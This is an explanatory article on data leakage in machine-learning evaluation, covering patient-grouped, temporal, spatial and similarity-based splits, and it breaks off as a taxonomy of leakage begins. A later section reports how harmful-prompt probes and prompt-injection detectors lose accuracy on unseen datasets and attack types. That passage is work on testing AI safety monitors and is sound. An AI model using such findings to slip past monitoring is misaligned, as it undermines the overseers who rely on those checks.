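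A random split is the correct choice in the last row. If radiologists have labelled a random 8,000 of the 10,000 X-rays and want software to label the other 2,000, the model will have been trained on other images of nearly every patient, and the test should reproduce that overlap.

Many hospitals see both new and returning patients, and a single accuracy figure can't describe how well a model does on each group. In the coin-flip example, a model trained on the whole archive would be right about every returning patient and half of the new ones. If 30% of next year's patients were returning, its overall accuracy would be 65%. The developer should test the two groups separately so that each hospital can weight the results by its own mix of patients.

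### How group K-fold works

Group K-fold is cross-validation in which the folds consist of people instead of records. For the full X-ray archive and five folds:

1. List the 2,500 patients, each once, regardless of how many images they have.
2. Shuffle this list and deal it into five parts of 500 patients.
3. Put all the images of the first 500 patients into the test fold, here 2,000 images, and train on the images of the other 2,000 patients.
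4. Repeat this with each of the other parts as the test fold, so that every patient is in a test fold exactly once.

The validation data for tuning should also come from patients in the training part whose records are not used to fit the model. Otherwise tuning will favour settings that help the model recognise individual patients. Before training, it is worth checking that no patient number occurs on both sides of the split and that no patient has two numbers.

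A group can be any set of records that has to stay on the same side of the split, such as those from one family or one recording session. If records are related in more than one way, the developer has to group indirectly linked records too. For example, if patient A is B's sister and B shares a recording session with C, all three belong in the same group when both kinds of relation could leak information between the training and test sets.

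When some patients have many more images than others, folds with the same number of patients can contain very different numbers of images. An average over images also gives a patient with 40 X-rays forty times the weight of a patient with one. To measure accuracy for a typical patient, the developer can average within each patient first, then across patients. Stratified group K-fold is designed to also give each fold the same mix of classes, but the match is often only approximate because it can't split a patient's images between folds.

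Holding out one person at a time leaves as much training data as possible, but Varoquaux advises against such small test sets and recommends testing on 10 to 20% of the data. If each person's diagnosis is the same in all their records, a one-person test set also contains only one class, so it has no pairs of positive and negative cases from which to calculate an AUC.

### Why few people mean wide error bars

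For a claim about new patients, the sample size is closer to the number of people than to the number of records. Brookshire and colleagues had roughly 15,000 EEG segments, but their 95% interval for accuracy on new people ran from 43.1% to 64.8%. A 95% interval for the share of heads in 98 coin tosses, one per participant, would have almost the same width, about ten points on either side.

More records per person help only up to a limit. If the results for two records of the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance formula for clustered questions implies that records from $n$ people never give more precision than $n/\rho$ independent records. With 30 people and a correlation of 0.5, even a million records give no more precision than 60 independent ones.

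Albzour's final test used 1,867 cell images from only 28 people, none of whom appeared in the training data. To get an interval for the best network's AUC, Albzour repeatedly drew 28 people with replacement, took all their images, and recalculated the AUC. The 95% interval ran from 0.767 to 0.934. Treating the images as independent would give an interval about 0.03 wide, less than a fifth as wide. By this comparison, the 1,867 images gave about as much information as 60 independent ones.

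Comparisons between models need the same caution. Albzour reports a p-value of about $6\times10^{-25}$ for the best network's lead over LightGBM, but the standard test treats the images as independent, so the p-value greatly overstates the evidence. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap is too pessimistic, since both models were evaluated on the same people. A better method is to resample the 28 people repeatedly and calculate the difference between the two AUCs each time, which keeps the comparison paired and each person's images together.

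The small number of people also makes a disappointing result hard to explain. LightGBM's AUC was 0.880 in cross-validation by person but only 0.744 on the 28 new people. The training and test images may differ systematically, or these 28 people may just have been difficult cases. Researchers could find out by adding cells from more people, but not by adding more cells from the same people.

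## Should data from different times and places be split at random?

A random split is appropriate if the model only has to fill gaps in a period or region that the data cover evenly. If it has to predict later dates or places far from any data, a random split usually overstates its performance. Splitting by person works because people are separate units, but days and places have no such boundaries. A day strongly resembles the day before it, weakly resembles a day a week earlier, and hardly resembles a day a year earlier.

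### Filling gaps is easier than forecasting

Autocorrelation is the correlation between values of the same quantity at different times or places. Suppose a hospital counts its emergency admissions every day and subtracts the effects of season and weekday. The adjusted counts on successive days have a correlation of $\varphi=0.9$, and each count depends on the past only through the day before. The best forecast $h$ days ahead then leaves a share $1-\varphi^{2h}$ of the variance unexplained. If a day is missing but the days on either side are known, the best estimate leaves only $(1-\varphi^2)/(1+\varphi^2)$ unexplained.

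| Day to predict | Known days | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| A missing day in the past | The days before and after it | 90% |
| Tomorrow | All days up to today | 81% |
| A week from now | All days up to today | 23% |
| 30 days from now | All days up to today | 0.2% |

A random split with 80% of the days for training mostly tests the case in the first row. About 64% of the test days have both neighbouring days in the training set, and 96% have at least one. A model whose only input is the date can explain about 88% of the variance in such a test by interpolating, but would explain only 23% when forecasting a week ahead. Shuffling makes the test days exchangeable with the training days, but not with next month's days. Leaving out the date doesn't necessarily help, because the model can infer it from any input that changes steadily, such as a running patient number.

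A random split also hides drift, which is a change over time in the data or in the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, fraudsters change their methods when banks learn to detect the old ones. A random split puts examples from before and after each change into the training set, but a bank's software has to detect fraud by methods that nobody has used yet.

### Forward tests, blocks and gaps

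Forward evaluation, also called walk-forward evaluation, always trains on the past and tests on the future. With ten years of admissions, it could work like this:

1. Train on years 1 to 5 and test on year 6.
2. Add year 6 to the training set and test on year 7.
3. Continue up to year 10, which gives five scores.

The spread of the five scores matters as much as their average, because a single test year contains less information than 365 independent days would. If losses on successive days had a correlation of 0.9, the year would be about as informative as 19 independent days. Forward evaluation also never tests on the first five years, and it trains its early models on less data than the final one.

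Blocked cross-validation uses the data more fully. Each year is one fold, and the model trains on the other nine, including later ones. *On the use of cross validation for time series predictor evaluation* recommends this as the standard method for time series. The method works well if the process is stable, but if the process drifts, training on later years lets the model learn from changes that a real forecaster couldn't have seen. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* notes that researchers haven't agreed on a single approach.

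Even with blocks, the first and last days of a test year have close neighbours in the training set. To address this, Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed *h*-block cross-validation in 1994, which leaves $h$ observations on each side of the test data out of the training set. According to *Asymptotics of K-Fold Cross Validation*, Racine improved the method in 2000 and showed that the probability of selecting the best-predicting model approaches 1 as the series grows.

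A gap is also necessary if labels take time to become known. Suppose the model predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. On 1 January, the hospital doesn't yet have final labels for most of the patients it discharged in December. A forward test that starts on that day should therefore leave the last 30 days of discharges out of the training set, or it will use labels from the future.

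The gap should match the delay in actual use, so a longer gap isn't always better. If the hospital will forecast tomorrow's admissions from data up to today, a test with a 30-day gap would show almost no skill, even though the real forecasts would explain 81% of the variance.

### When ordinary K-fold works for time series

An autoregressive model predicts a value from the values just before it. To train one, the developer turns the series into rows, each with a few days' admissions as inputs and the next day's as the label. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, show that ordinary K-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated.

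In the admissions example, once the model has yesterday's number, earlier numbers don't improve its prediction of today's. The remaining error is random and independent from day to day, so training on neighbouring rows doesn't help the model predict it. Shuffled K-fold therefore gives about the same result as a one-day-ahead forecast, 81%. If the model used too few past days, its successive errors would be correlated and this argument would fail. In experiments by Bergmeir and colleagues, K-fold compared favourably with testing on the end of the series and with cross-validation that leaves gaps.

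*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, argues that some bias generally remains even under such conditions. It can arise, for example, because a test day's admissions are the label in one row and an input in the next. If the next row is in the training set, the fitted coefficients depend slightly on the error the test is meant to measure. Each row has less influence as the series gets longer, so the bias is mainly a concern for short series.

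### Predicting which lines of code will disappear

A forward test can give a much lower score than a random split for reasons that have little to do with time. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied 120 software projects and trained models to predict how soon programmers would remove a line of code. An early model reached an AUC of 0.92 at predicting which lines would be removed within 90 days, which Gurov considered implausibly high.

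To find out why, Gurov kept the model and lines the same and changed only the split. The table shows the results for lines that disappeared with their whole file or in a large deletion. Concordance is the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks correctly by lifetime, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Split | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| Lines removed together stay on the same side | 0.77 |
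| By commit | About 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

Gurov attributes most of the 0.11 difference between the first and last rows to commits, which are batches of changes that a programmer saves together. Lines from the same commit are similar in context and in what later happens to them, and a split by file puts them in both the training and test sets, just as a split by image does with one patient's X-rays. Splitting by commit removes about 0.08 of the 0.11 without taking time into account. The inputs contain no information from the future, since each was already known when the line was written.

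The forward test was still useful because it showed how unstable the model was. Over five starting dates between July 2022 and July 2024, the model's concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code at the time. The 0.72 in the table is the highest of these results. The average was 0.63 in one sample of lines and 0.67 in another, and part of that performance came from distinguishing projects that remove a lot of code from those that remove little. Among lines of the same project, the average was about 0.55, hardly better than chance.

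Small local edits were easier to predict. Their forward score was only about 0.06 below the score for the split by file and stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 at all five dates.

### How much does time matter in ordinary datasets?

Roth searched 1,853 public datasets for columns that looked like dates or times and found 129. He compared the AUC from a random split with the AUC from forward evaluation. Forward evaluation trains its early models on less data, which would lower its score even without drift, so he gave the random splits the same training and test sizes and changed only the order of the rows.

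| Datasets | Number | Mean inflation of the AUC by random splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine dates or times | 14 | 0.023 |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 |
| Misleading column names, such as "hours-per-week" | 23 | 0.002 |

The currency datasets served as a control because Roth expected them to contain no pattern over time that a model could use. The near-zero results for the last two groups suggest the method doesn't produce inflation where there is none.

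The figure of 0.023 is much less certain. It comes from only 14 datasets, and the inflation was positive in eight of them (57%). If positive and negative results were equally likely, eight or more would be positive about 40% of the time. A few datasets account for much of the average. Roth reports 0.03 for electricity prices and 0.02 for road safety, but 0.12 for a sample of 20,000 credit card transactions. On all 284,000 transactions, the inflation was only 0.013. Public benchmarks also seldom include complicated inputs, such as averages over past weeks, that can leak future information into a company's own data. Roth says the inflation in such data can be much larger.

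### A forest map that worked only near its data

Data from different places have the same problem as data from different days. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied how well satellite images and environmental data can predict forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. Their data came from logging inventories in central Africa that covered 11.8 million trees. They averaged the measurements over one-kilometre squares and trained a random forest on nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

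They compared random ten-fold cross-validation with a spatial version, in which each of 44 clusters of neighbouring squares was a fold. $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, roughly the share of the variation that the model explains:

| Evaluation | $R^2$ | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial cross-validation | 0.14 | 77.5 |
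| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

In a second experiment, they tested one square at a time and removed all training squares within a certain distance of it. $R^2$ was 0.50 without this buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 km, and almost zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was autocorrelated up to about 120 km, so the model apparently worked only where its training data included similar forest nearby.

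Two further checks support this explanation. A model given only the coordinates of each square predicted biomass about as well as the full model at every buffer distance. When Ploton and colleagues predicted the coordinates from climate, terrain and reflected light, the typical error was only about 25 km, so these variables together identify a place much as an EEG identifies a person.

A common diagnostic would have missed the problem. Statisticians often check whether a model's errors at neighbouring places are similar, since similar errors suggest that the model has missed a spatial pattern. Under random cross-validation the errors showed no such similarity, because the model had picked up the pattern from the training squares next to each test square.

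### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that autocorrelation doesn't invalidate an accuracy estimate if the test locations are a random sample of the mapped area. The accuracy of a finished map is its average accuracy over all of its squares, which can be estimated by measuring the biomass in randomly chosen squares and comparing it with the map. As in the hospital's audit of last year's X-rays, the estimate is valid because the test squares are drawn at random, even if some are next to training squares. Many other squares on the map are also next to training squares, and the random sample includes them in the right proportion.

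Locations can have different chances of being drawn, as long as each chance is known and above zero. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps from satellite data, therefore recommends stratified random sampling as a good general choice.

Splitting existing data at random differs from sampling locations at random, because the split can only draw on places that were already measured. If all the measurements come from logging concessions, the test set will contain only squares from the concessions, and the test won't measure how well the model performs in the forest between them.

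Wadoux and colleagues tested the methods in a simulation. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate each model's real error over the entire area. They trained random forests on 500 squares at a time and repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the squares. A separate random sample of 500 test squares gave unbiased error estimates in all three cases. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread over the whole area, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error, and the version with buffers did so greatly in all three cases.

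This is because the test measured predictions at distances that hardly occurred on the map. When 500 training squares are scattered at random over this area, an average place on the map is about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffer had a radius of 350 km, slightly more than the range of the autocorrelation. Removing whole regions can also remove all training examples of a certain climate or soil, so the model has to extrapolate when it is tested there. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to make the test data independent of the training data without causing this problem.

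### How both sides can be right

Ploton and colleagues showed that their model predicted poorly far from its data, which matters to anyone who wants to use it in an unsampled region or learn whether satellite images reveal biomass. Wadoux and colleagues were interested in a map's average error, and for that purpose it is fine if a prediction is good only because there is a measurement nearby. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) similarly distinguishes the accuracy of a map from the performance of a model. Wadoux and colleagues object that studies of spatial cross-validation rarely define what it means to validate a model rather than a map.

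One formula covers both cases. If $e(d)$ is a model's expected error at a distance $d$ from the nearest training site, and $p(d)$ is the share of predictions made at that distance, the average error is

$$\sum_d p(d)\,e(d).$$

Random cross-validation, spatial cross-validation and the finished map can have nearly the same $e(d)$ but very different $p(d)$. The next table applies the African model's results to two imaginary maps, on the assumptions that $R^2$ is the share of variance explained and that biomass varies equally at all distances.

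| Distance to the nearest training site | $R^2$ | Share of a well-sampled map | Share of a poorly sampled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close | 0.50 | 80% | 10% |
| About 50 km | 0.15 | 15% | 40% |
| Over 100 km | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| Average $R^2$ | | 0.42 | 0.11 |

For both maps, random cross-validation would give about 0.50 and a buffer of more than 100 km would give zero. Ploton and colleagues' data came in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them. Wadoux and colleagues themselves found that random cross-validation overestimates even the average accuracy of a map when the data are clustered like this.

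The two sides have since moved closer together. In 2022, several of the people behind the Amazon simulation, including Wadoux, published *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, which suggested, among other approaches, weighting the results by how densely each area had been sampled. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found clear benefits of spatial cross-validation for judging predictive models, but said these results were unlikely to apply to the accuracy of maps.

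### Matching the test to the map

If nobody can collect a random sample of new measurements, the developer can at least choose folds that reproduce the distances in the intended use. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue for this instead of either random folds or folds that are as independent as possible. The procedure has three steps:

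1. For every place on the map, calculate the distance to the nearest training site.
2. Divide the training sites into folds, and for every held-out site calculate the distance to the nearest site in the other folds.
3. Choose the division for which the two sets of distances have the most similar distributions.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an earlier version that holds out one site at a time and removes nearby training sites until the distributions match. Brenning and Suesse proposed a third approach in 2026, which keeps the folds unchanged and gives more weight to the test results that resemble the intended use.

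The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For two lists of equal length, it is the average difference between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted. Suppose three held-out sites are 1, 2 and 3 km from their nearest training sites, and three places on the map are 2, 10 and 30 km from theirs. The differences are 1, 8 and 27 km, so the Wasserstein distance is 12 km. A large value is a sign that the test is easier or harder than the real task.

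Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with four arrangements of the training sites: spread at random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one on the map. Folds with matched distances gave reliable estimates in the first three cases, while random folds did so only in the first. The distances between spatial blocks were too long in every case except the last.

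In the last case, even matched folds and spatial blocks overestimated the model's accuracy. The new region had conditions that didn't occur in the training data, and no way of splitting those data can show how accurate the model will be there. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend limiting both the map and its accuracy figure to the "area of applicability", where the inputs differ from the training data by no more than those at the test sites did during cross-validation. Within this area, the estimates were closer to the true accuracy. Random folds make the area much smaller because their test sites are so similar to the training sites, so a high score from random cross-validation can be correct but apply to only a small part of the map.

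## How similar may test examples be to training examples?

Test examples may be about as similar to the training examples as the cases on which the model will be used. If many test examples are near-copies of training examples and future cases won't be, the score will be too high. Patient numbers and dates can be used to identify related examples, but many datasets contain near-copies that nobody has labelled as related, such as slightly different versions of a protein, a joke or a computer file. The developer then has to find these near-copies before splitting the data.

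### Splitting by similarity

Antimicrobial peptides are short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop them from growing. As Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, explain, evolution changes such molecules step by step, which produces families whose members look alike and tend to behave alike. A model can then predict a test peptide's potency from the average of its family without learning what makes a peptide potent. The following procedure keeps families together:

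1. Choose a measure of similarity. For peptides this can be sequence identity, the share of positions at which two aligned sequences have the same amino acid.
2. Link every two peptides whose similarity is above a threshold, such as 50%.
3. Put all peptides that are connected by a chain of links into one group.
4. Assign each group as a whole to training or test.

As with indirectly linked patient records, a group can include peptides that don't resemble each other. Any two peptides whose similarity is above the threshold are in the same group, so they always end up on the same side of the split.

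Ordinary clustering programs often don't guarantee that similar items stay on the same side of the split. Some build each cluster around a central example. For example, if four items lie on a line at 0, 4, 6 and 10, a program that uses 0 and 10 as centres will form the clusters {0, 4} and {6, 10}. If items less than 5 apart count as similar, the items at 4 and 6 are the most similar pair, yet one may go to training and the other to the test. Other programs miss similar pairs because they skip most comparisons to save time. The 11,059 peptides in Lavertu and colleagues' dataset form 61 million pairs, and a million peptides would form 500 billion. Their program, Refnd, also avoids comparing every pair, so it misses a few similar pairs too.

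The weakness of linking is that, in a dense dataset, chains of links can join nearly everything into one group, which leaves nothing to split. The four points on the line form a single group, since 0 is linked to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 to 10. Refnd can cut such a group where links are sparse and then delete every training example that is still linked to a test example. If it cuts between 4 and 6 and tests on {6, 10}, it deletes 4, which leaves only 0 for training.

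### How leakage can distort a comparison

Lavertu and colleagues used the peptides to compare a linear regression with a small neural network. Both models predicted how strongly each peptide inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*, using the same input, a list of 960 numbers from a protein language model. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten splits of each kind. Both Refnd and MMseqs2, a widely used clustering program, used a threshold of 50% identity.

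| Split | Linear regression | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.065 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 | 0.022 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 | −0.011 |

All three training sets were the same size, so a lack of data doesn't explain the lower scores. MMseqs2 still left many test peptides more than 50% identical to a training peptide, while Refnd left only a few. The linear regression's lead in the last row is too small to matter, because the correlations varied by almost 0.04 from split to split. But a developer who relied on the random split would choose the neural network for an advantage that disappears on new peptide families.

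Leakage may not explain the network's whole advantage. In one of the random splits, 1,494 test peptides were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, and the network led 0.729 to 0.631 on these. On the 231 test peptides that were at most 50% identical to any training peptide, both models did much worse, but the network still led 0.498 to 0.448. This smaller lead may be due to chance, since it comes from so few peptides in a single split.

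### Why removing the closest pairs may not be enough

*Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is enough to keep only the most obviously related examples on the same side of the split. Simple classifiers used pictures of 1,854 kinds of things to predict attributes such as "has four legs", which is true of both dogs and chairs. If the training set contains many mammals, a classifier can do well on other mammals by recognising that they are mammals.

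The scores below are F1 scores for one image network, SigLIP, minus the score that guessing would achieve. F1 combines the share of predicted attributes that are right with the share of true attributes that the classifier finds. The last column, averaged over four networks, measures how much the classifiers' success depended on attributes being concentrated in one category, such as mammals or containers.

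| Split | Score above chance | Dependence on category |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 0.37 |
| Obvious pairs, such as cup and mug, kept together | 43.7 | 0.36 |
| Kinds with the closest relatives all in training | 42.8 | 0.36 |
| Whole clusters of similar kinds kept together | 39.9 | 0.12 |
| Whole categories kept together | 32.1 | 0.06 |

Keeping obvious pairs together hardly helped, because the pairs covered only 12% of the kinds. The similarity ranking in the third row left about 60% of them ungrouped. A dog in the test set may have no very close match in the training set, but the training set still contains many other four-legged mammals. Clustering worked better because it put every kind into a group, even though it can separate close neighbours at the edges of clusters.

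### Predictions about pairs

Some models make predictions about pairs, for example whether two proteins bind. If the developer splits the pairs at random, no pair is in both the training and test sets, but most proteins are, because each usually occurs in several pairs. In 2012 Park and Marcotte therefore sorted test pairs into three classes, according to whether both proteins, one or neither also occurred in the training pairs.

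Suppose each protein occurs in $d$ pairs and 80% of the pairs go to training. A protein in a test pair then has $d-1$ other pairs, and at least one of them is in the training set with probability $q=1-0.2^{\,d-1}$. If the two proteins are independent in this respect, the shares of the three classes are $q^2$, $2q(1-q)$ and $(1-q)^2$:

| Pairs per protein | Both known | One known | Neither known |
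|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |

The pairs that people want predictions for can look very different. According to *SPRINT*, a paper about a program that predicts protein interactions, Park and Marcotte found that both proteins were known in only 19.2% of the human pairs in a large database, one in 49.2% and neither in 31.6%. These shares are almost exactly what the formulas give for $q=0.44$, as if the training data covered 44% of the proteins and the pairs had formed at random.

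Deep-learning programs for this task typically report accuracies of 95 to 99%. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, retrained six of them on seven datasets to find out why. One reason is that some proteins occur only in interacting pairs and others only in non-interacting ones. In one dataset, a model could get about 86.5% of the test pairs right from this information alone. If it guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

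$$0.865+0.135\times0.5\approx0.93.$$

Bernett and colleagues then shuffled the interactions in the training data, so that each protein kept roughly the same number of partners but had the wrong ones. The training data no longer showed which proteins bind to each other, but accuracy on the real test pairs was still as high as 97%.

They also divided the proteins into two blocks with as little similarity between them as possible. Programs trained on pairs from one block and tested on pairs from the other did no better than chance, or only slightly better. The smaller training set wasn't the cause, since training on a similar number of pairs with one protein from each block still gave excellent results. On a new dataset that Bernett and colleagues built on the same principle, the best program reached 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

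Even that dataset could be separated more strictly. DataSAIL is a program that searches for the split with the least similarity between the training and test sets. The *Addendum* to its paper gives the new dataset a leakage score of 0.36, compared with 0.05 for DataSAIL's own split.

If training and test pairs may not share any protein, the developer has to discard many pairs. Suppose 80% of the proteins go to training and 20% to the test. Then 64% of random pairs lie entirely within the training proteins and 4% within the test proteins. The other 32% have one protein from each group, so they have to be left out.

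When each example pairs two things, sometimes only one of them needs to be new in the test set. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a method for steering a language model's answers towards a given concept. Each example in its data pairs a concept with an instruction, and the test set has new concepts but the same instructions as the training set. The test is therefore appropriate for evaluating the method on new concepts with familiar instructions, but not on new instructions.

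### Copies in code and text

Programmers often copy files from one project to another, and in 2019 Miltiadis Allamanis showed that such duplicates inflate the scores of models trained on code. In 2021 Patrick Lewis and colleagues found that about 30% of the test questions in popular question-answering datasets had a near-duplicate in the training set.

Preference data, which show which texts people like better, have similar problems. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts, from jokes to patents. Their rule is to keep related texts on the same side of the split, such as all stories written for one prompt, all answers to one question, or all texts from one magazine if the magazine is the natural unit. Some of the data also include a disguised author identifier, so researchers can check results on new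 authors.

One way to assign each unit to a split is with a hash, a function that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. In a dataset of caption contests, for example, each contest's number is hashed and the remainder after dividing by 100 determines its split, which sends about 80% of contests to training and 10% each to validation and test. A contest stays in the same split when the dataset grows, whereas a new shuffle with the same seed could move old test items into training. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) also splits by hash, because its training and test programs load the data separately and must produce the same split.

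Grouping related examples can leave very few independent units in the test set. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) keeps all of a simulated user's records on the same side of the split, so its 74 test items on one benchmark come from only three users.

Hashing the texts doesn't catch near-copies, since changing a single comma produces an unrelated number. The developer has to find the copies first. *When the Judge Acts* (2026), for example, removes repeated prompts before hashing. Spangher and colleagues break each joke into all its runs of five consecutive words and count two jokes as copies if at least 80% of the distinct runs in the pair appear in both. They link copies in chains, as in the peptide example, and keep one joke from each group.

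This catches long copies better than short ones. A joke of $n$ words has $n-4$ runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The share of common runs is then

$$\frac{n-9}{n+1}.$$

For a 20-word joke this is 52%, and it reaches 80% only at 49 words. The jokes in this dataset average 147 characters, or fewer than 30 words, so the check will miss many copies that differ by one word.

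### Holding out whole sources

A grouped split without any copies can still fail if the source of a text reveals its label. In Spangher and colleagues' caption data, the finalists came from the magazine's website and had curly quotation marks, while the other entries came from a research platform and had straight ones or none. A classifier told finalists from other entries with an AUC of 0.996, even though the split kept each contest together. After a first round of clean-up, its AUC fell to 0.730.

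Classifiers that detect harmful prompts are prone to the same problem, because developers usually train them on a mixture of public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The training data came from 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Fomin merged two of them for testing. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these 11 datasets also reveals the label. A separate probe identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy.

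In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUC was 0.912, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.17.

Part of this drop may come from how the AUC was calculated. It pools prompts from 17 test sets, each scored by a different probe, and those scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On one, it fell from 94.5% on the dataset's own test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out, and on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The cause of the drop is also uncertain. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the AUC, so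 Fomin doesn't claim that they explain the gap. A held-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack that the others lack.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on random splits of these datasets. One probe, on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 99.4% on a random split but detected only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench, neither of which it was trained on. Fomin's probe for the same model was trained on 16 datasets and detected 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 91% of those in AdvBench. The experiments differ in other respects, but training on more sources probably helped.

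Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on short word sequences scored above 95% on most of the random splits, so high scores on those splits don't require understanding harm. When they replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the rest of the wording, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still classified most of the new prompts as harmful.

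Developers can also hold out types of attack or topics instead of datasets. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a classifier on prompts built from shared templates. The classifier scored 100% on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack were left out of training. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), leaving out a risk topic made little difference for three of four topics, but accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, dropped to 62.2%. Prompts on different topics can still share the style of the collection they come from, so holding out a topic is usually an easier test than using prompts from a new source.

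Unseen datasets are also useful for comparing methods. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes for deception and sycophancy generalized better to other datasets when they used a few directions derived from role-played characters instead of the raw activations.

### Test items in the pretraining data

None of these splits separates the test questions from the training data if the language model was pretrained on those questions. Developers pretrain language models on much of the public web, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. If someone later fine-tunes a model on one half of a benchmark and tests it on the other, both halves may already have been in its pretraining data. In that case, the test questions influenced the model, so the argument for an unbiased score no longer applies.

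Suppose a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark. Its score will be

$$0.2\times100\%+0.8\times60\%=68\%.$$

Any random part of the benchmark contains about the same share of memorised questions, so repeated splits will keep giving about 68%.

A better test uses questions that have never been public or that people wrote after the pretraining data ended. Spangher and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 predicts preferences better than a list of written criteria does. To check whether pretraining exposure explained this result, they compared texts from before and after December 2023, when the model's pretraining data ended, on five tasks. The model's advantage was no larger on the earlier texts, which it could have trained on (difference in AUC −0.005, interval −0.033 to 0.023). A large effect of pretraining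 exposure is therefore unlikely for these five tasks. Dates are not a complete safeguard, since a joke posted in 2024 may be a copy of a much older one.

The peptide experiment may have a milder form of this problem. The protein language model used to represent the peptides could have trained on some of the test peptides or their relatives. But protein language models learn from sequences, so the training data would have included the test inputs without their measured potencies.

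### Can the separation be too strict?

Removing every test example that closely resembles a training example can make the test harder than the real task. Spammers send nearly the same message to thousands of people, so a spam filter will often receive close copies of messages it trained on. If those copies were removed from the test, the result would underestimate how well the filter works, as long as the copies in training are older than those in the test.

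Strict separation can also remove the examples a model needs to learn from. Fircă and colleagues had to drop 66 of their 277 attributes because they couldn't split them properly. If only mammals have a certain attribute and all mammals are in the test set, no algorithm can learn it from the training set.

For protein pairs, the right test depends on which pairs people will ask about. Bernett and colleagues themselves say that predictions are already very accurate for proteins that are in the training data or resemble them. Suppose a program is right about 95% of pairs if it knows both proteins, 75% if it knows one, and 50% if it knows neither:

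| Use | Both known | One known | Neither known | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing interactions between well-studied proteins | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Human pairs in Park and Marcotte's proportions | 19% | 49% | 32% | 71% |
| Studying entirely unfamiliar proteins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A random split of the pairs is close to the first use, but *SPRINT*'s figures show why it is wrong for the second. *Contribution of T Cell Receptor Alpha and Beta CDR3, MHC Typing* applies the same logic to receptors on immune cells and the peptides they bind. One of its tests pairs a new receptor with a known peptide, while another uses new combinations of known receptors and known peptides.

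Lavertu and colleagues recommend choosing the similarity threshold so that, as with matched distances for maps, test examples are about as similar to their nearest training examples as a sample of cases from actual use is. Without such a sample, the developer can report accuracy separately for close and distant test examples, as for returning and new patients.

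## How common is leakage, how large is its effect, and how is it found?

Leakage is common in the fields where people have looked for it, but nobody has measured how common it is in machine learning as a whole. A leak may leave the score unchanged or raise it from chance level to near-perfect, depending on what information leaks and whether the model can use it. Every detection method misses some kinds of leak, so developers need several.

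### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, combined 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. They sort the leaks into eight types. The examples here apply these to the X-ray software:

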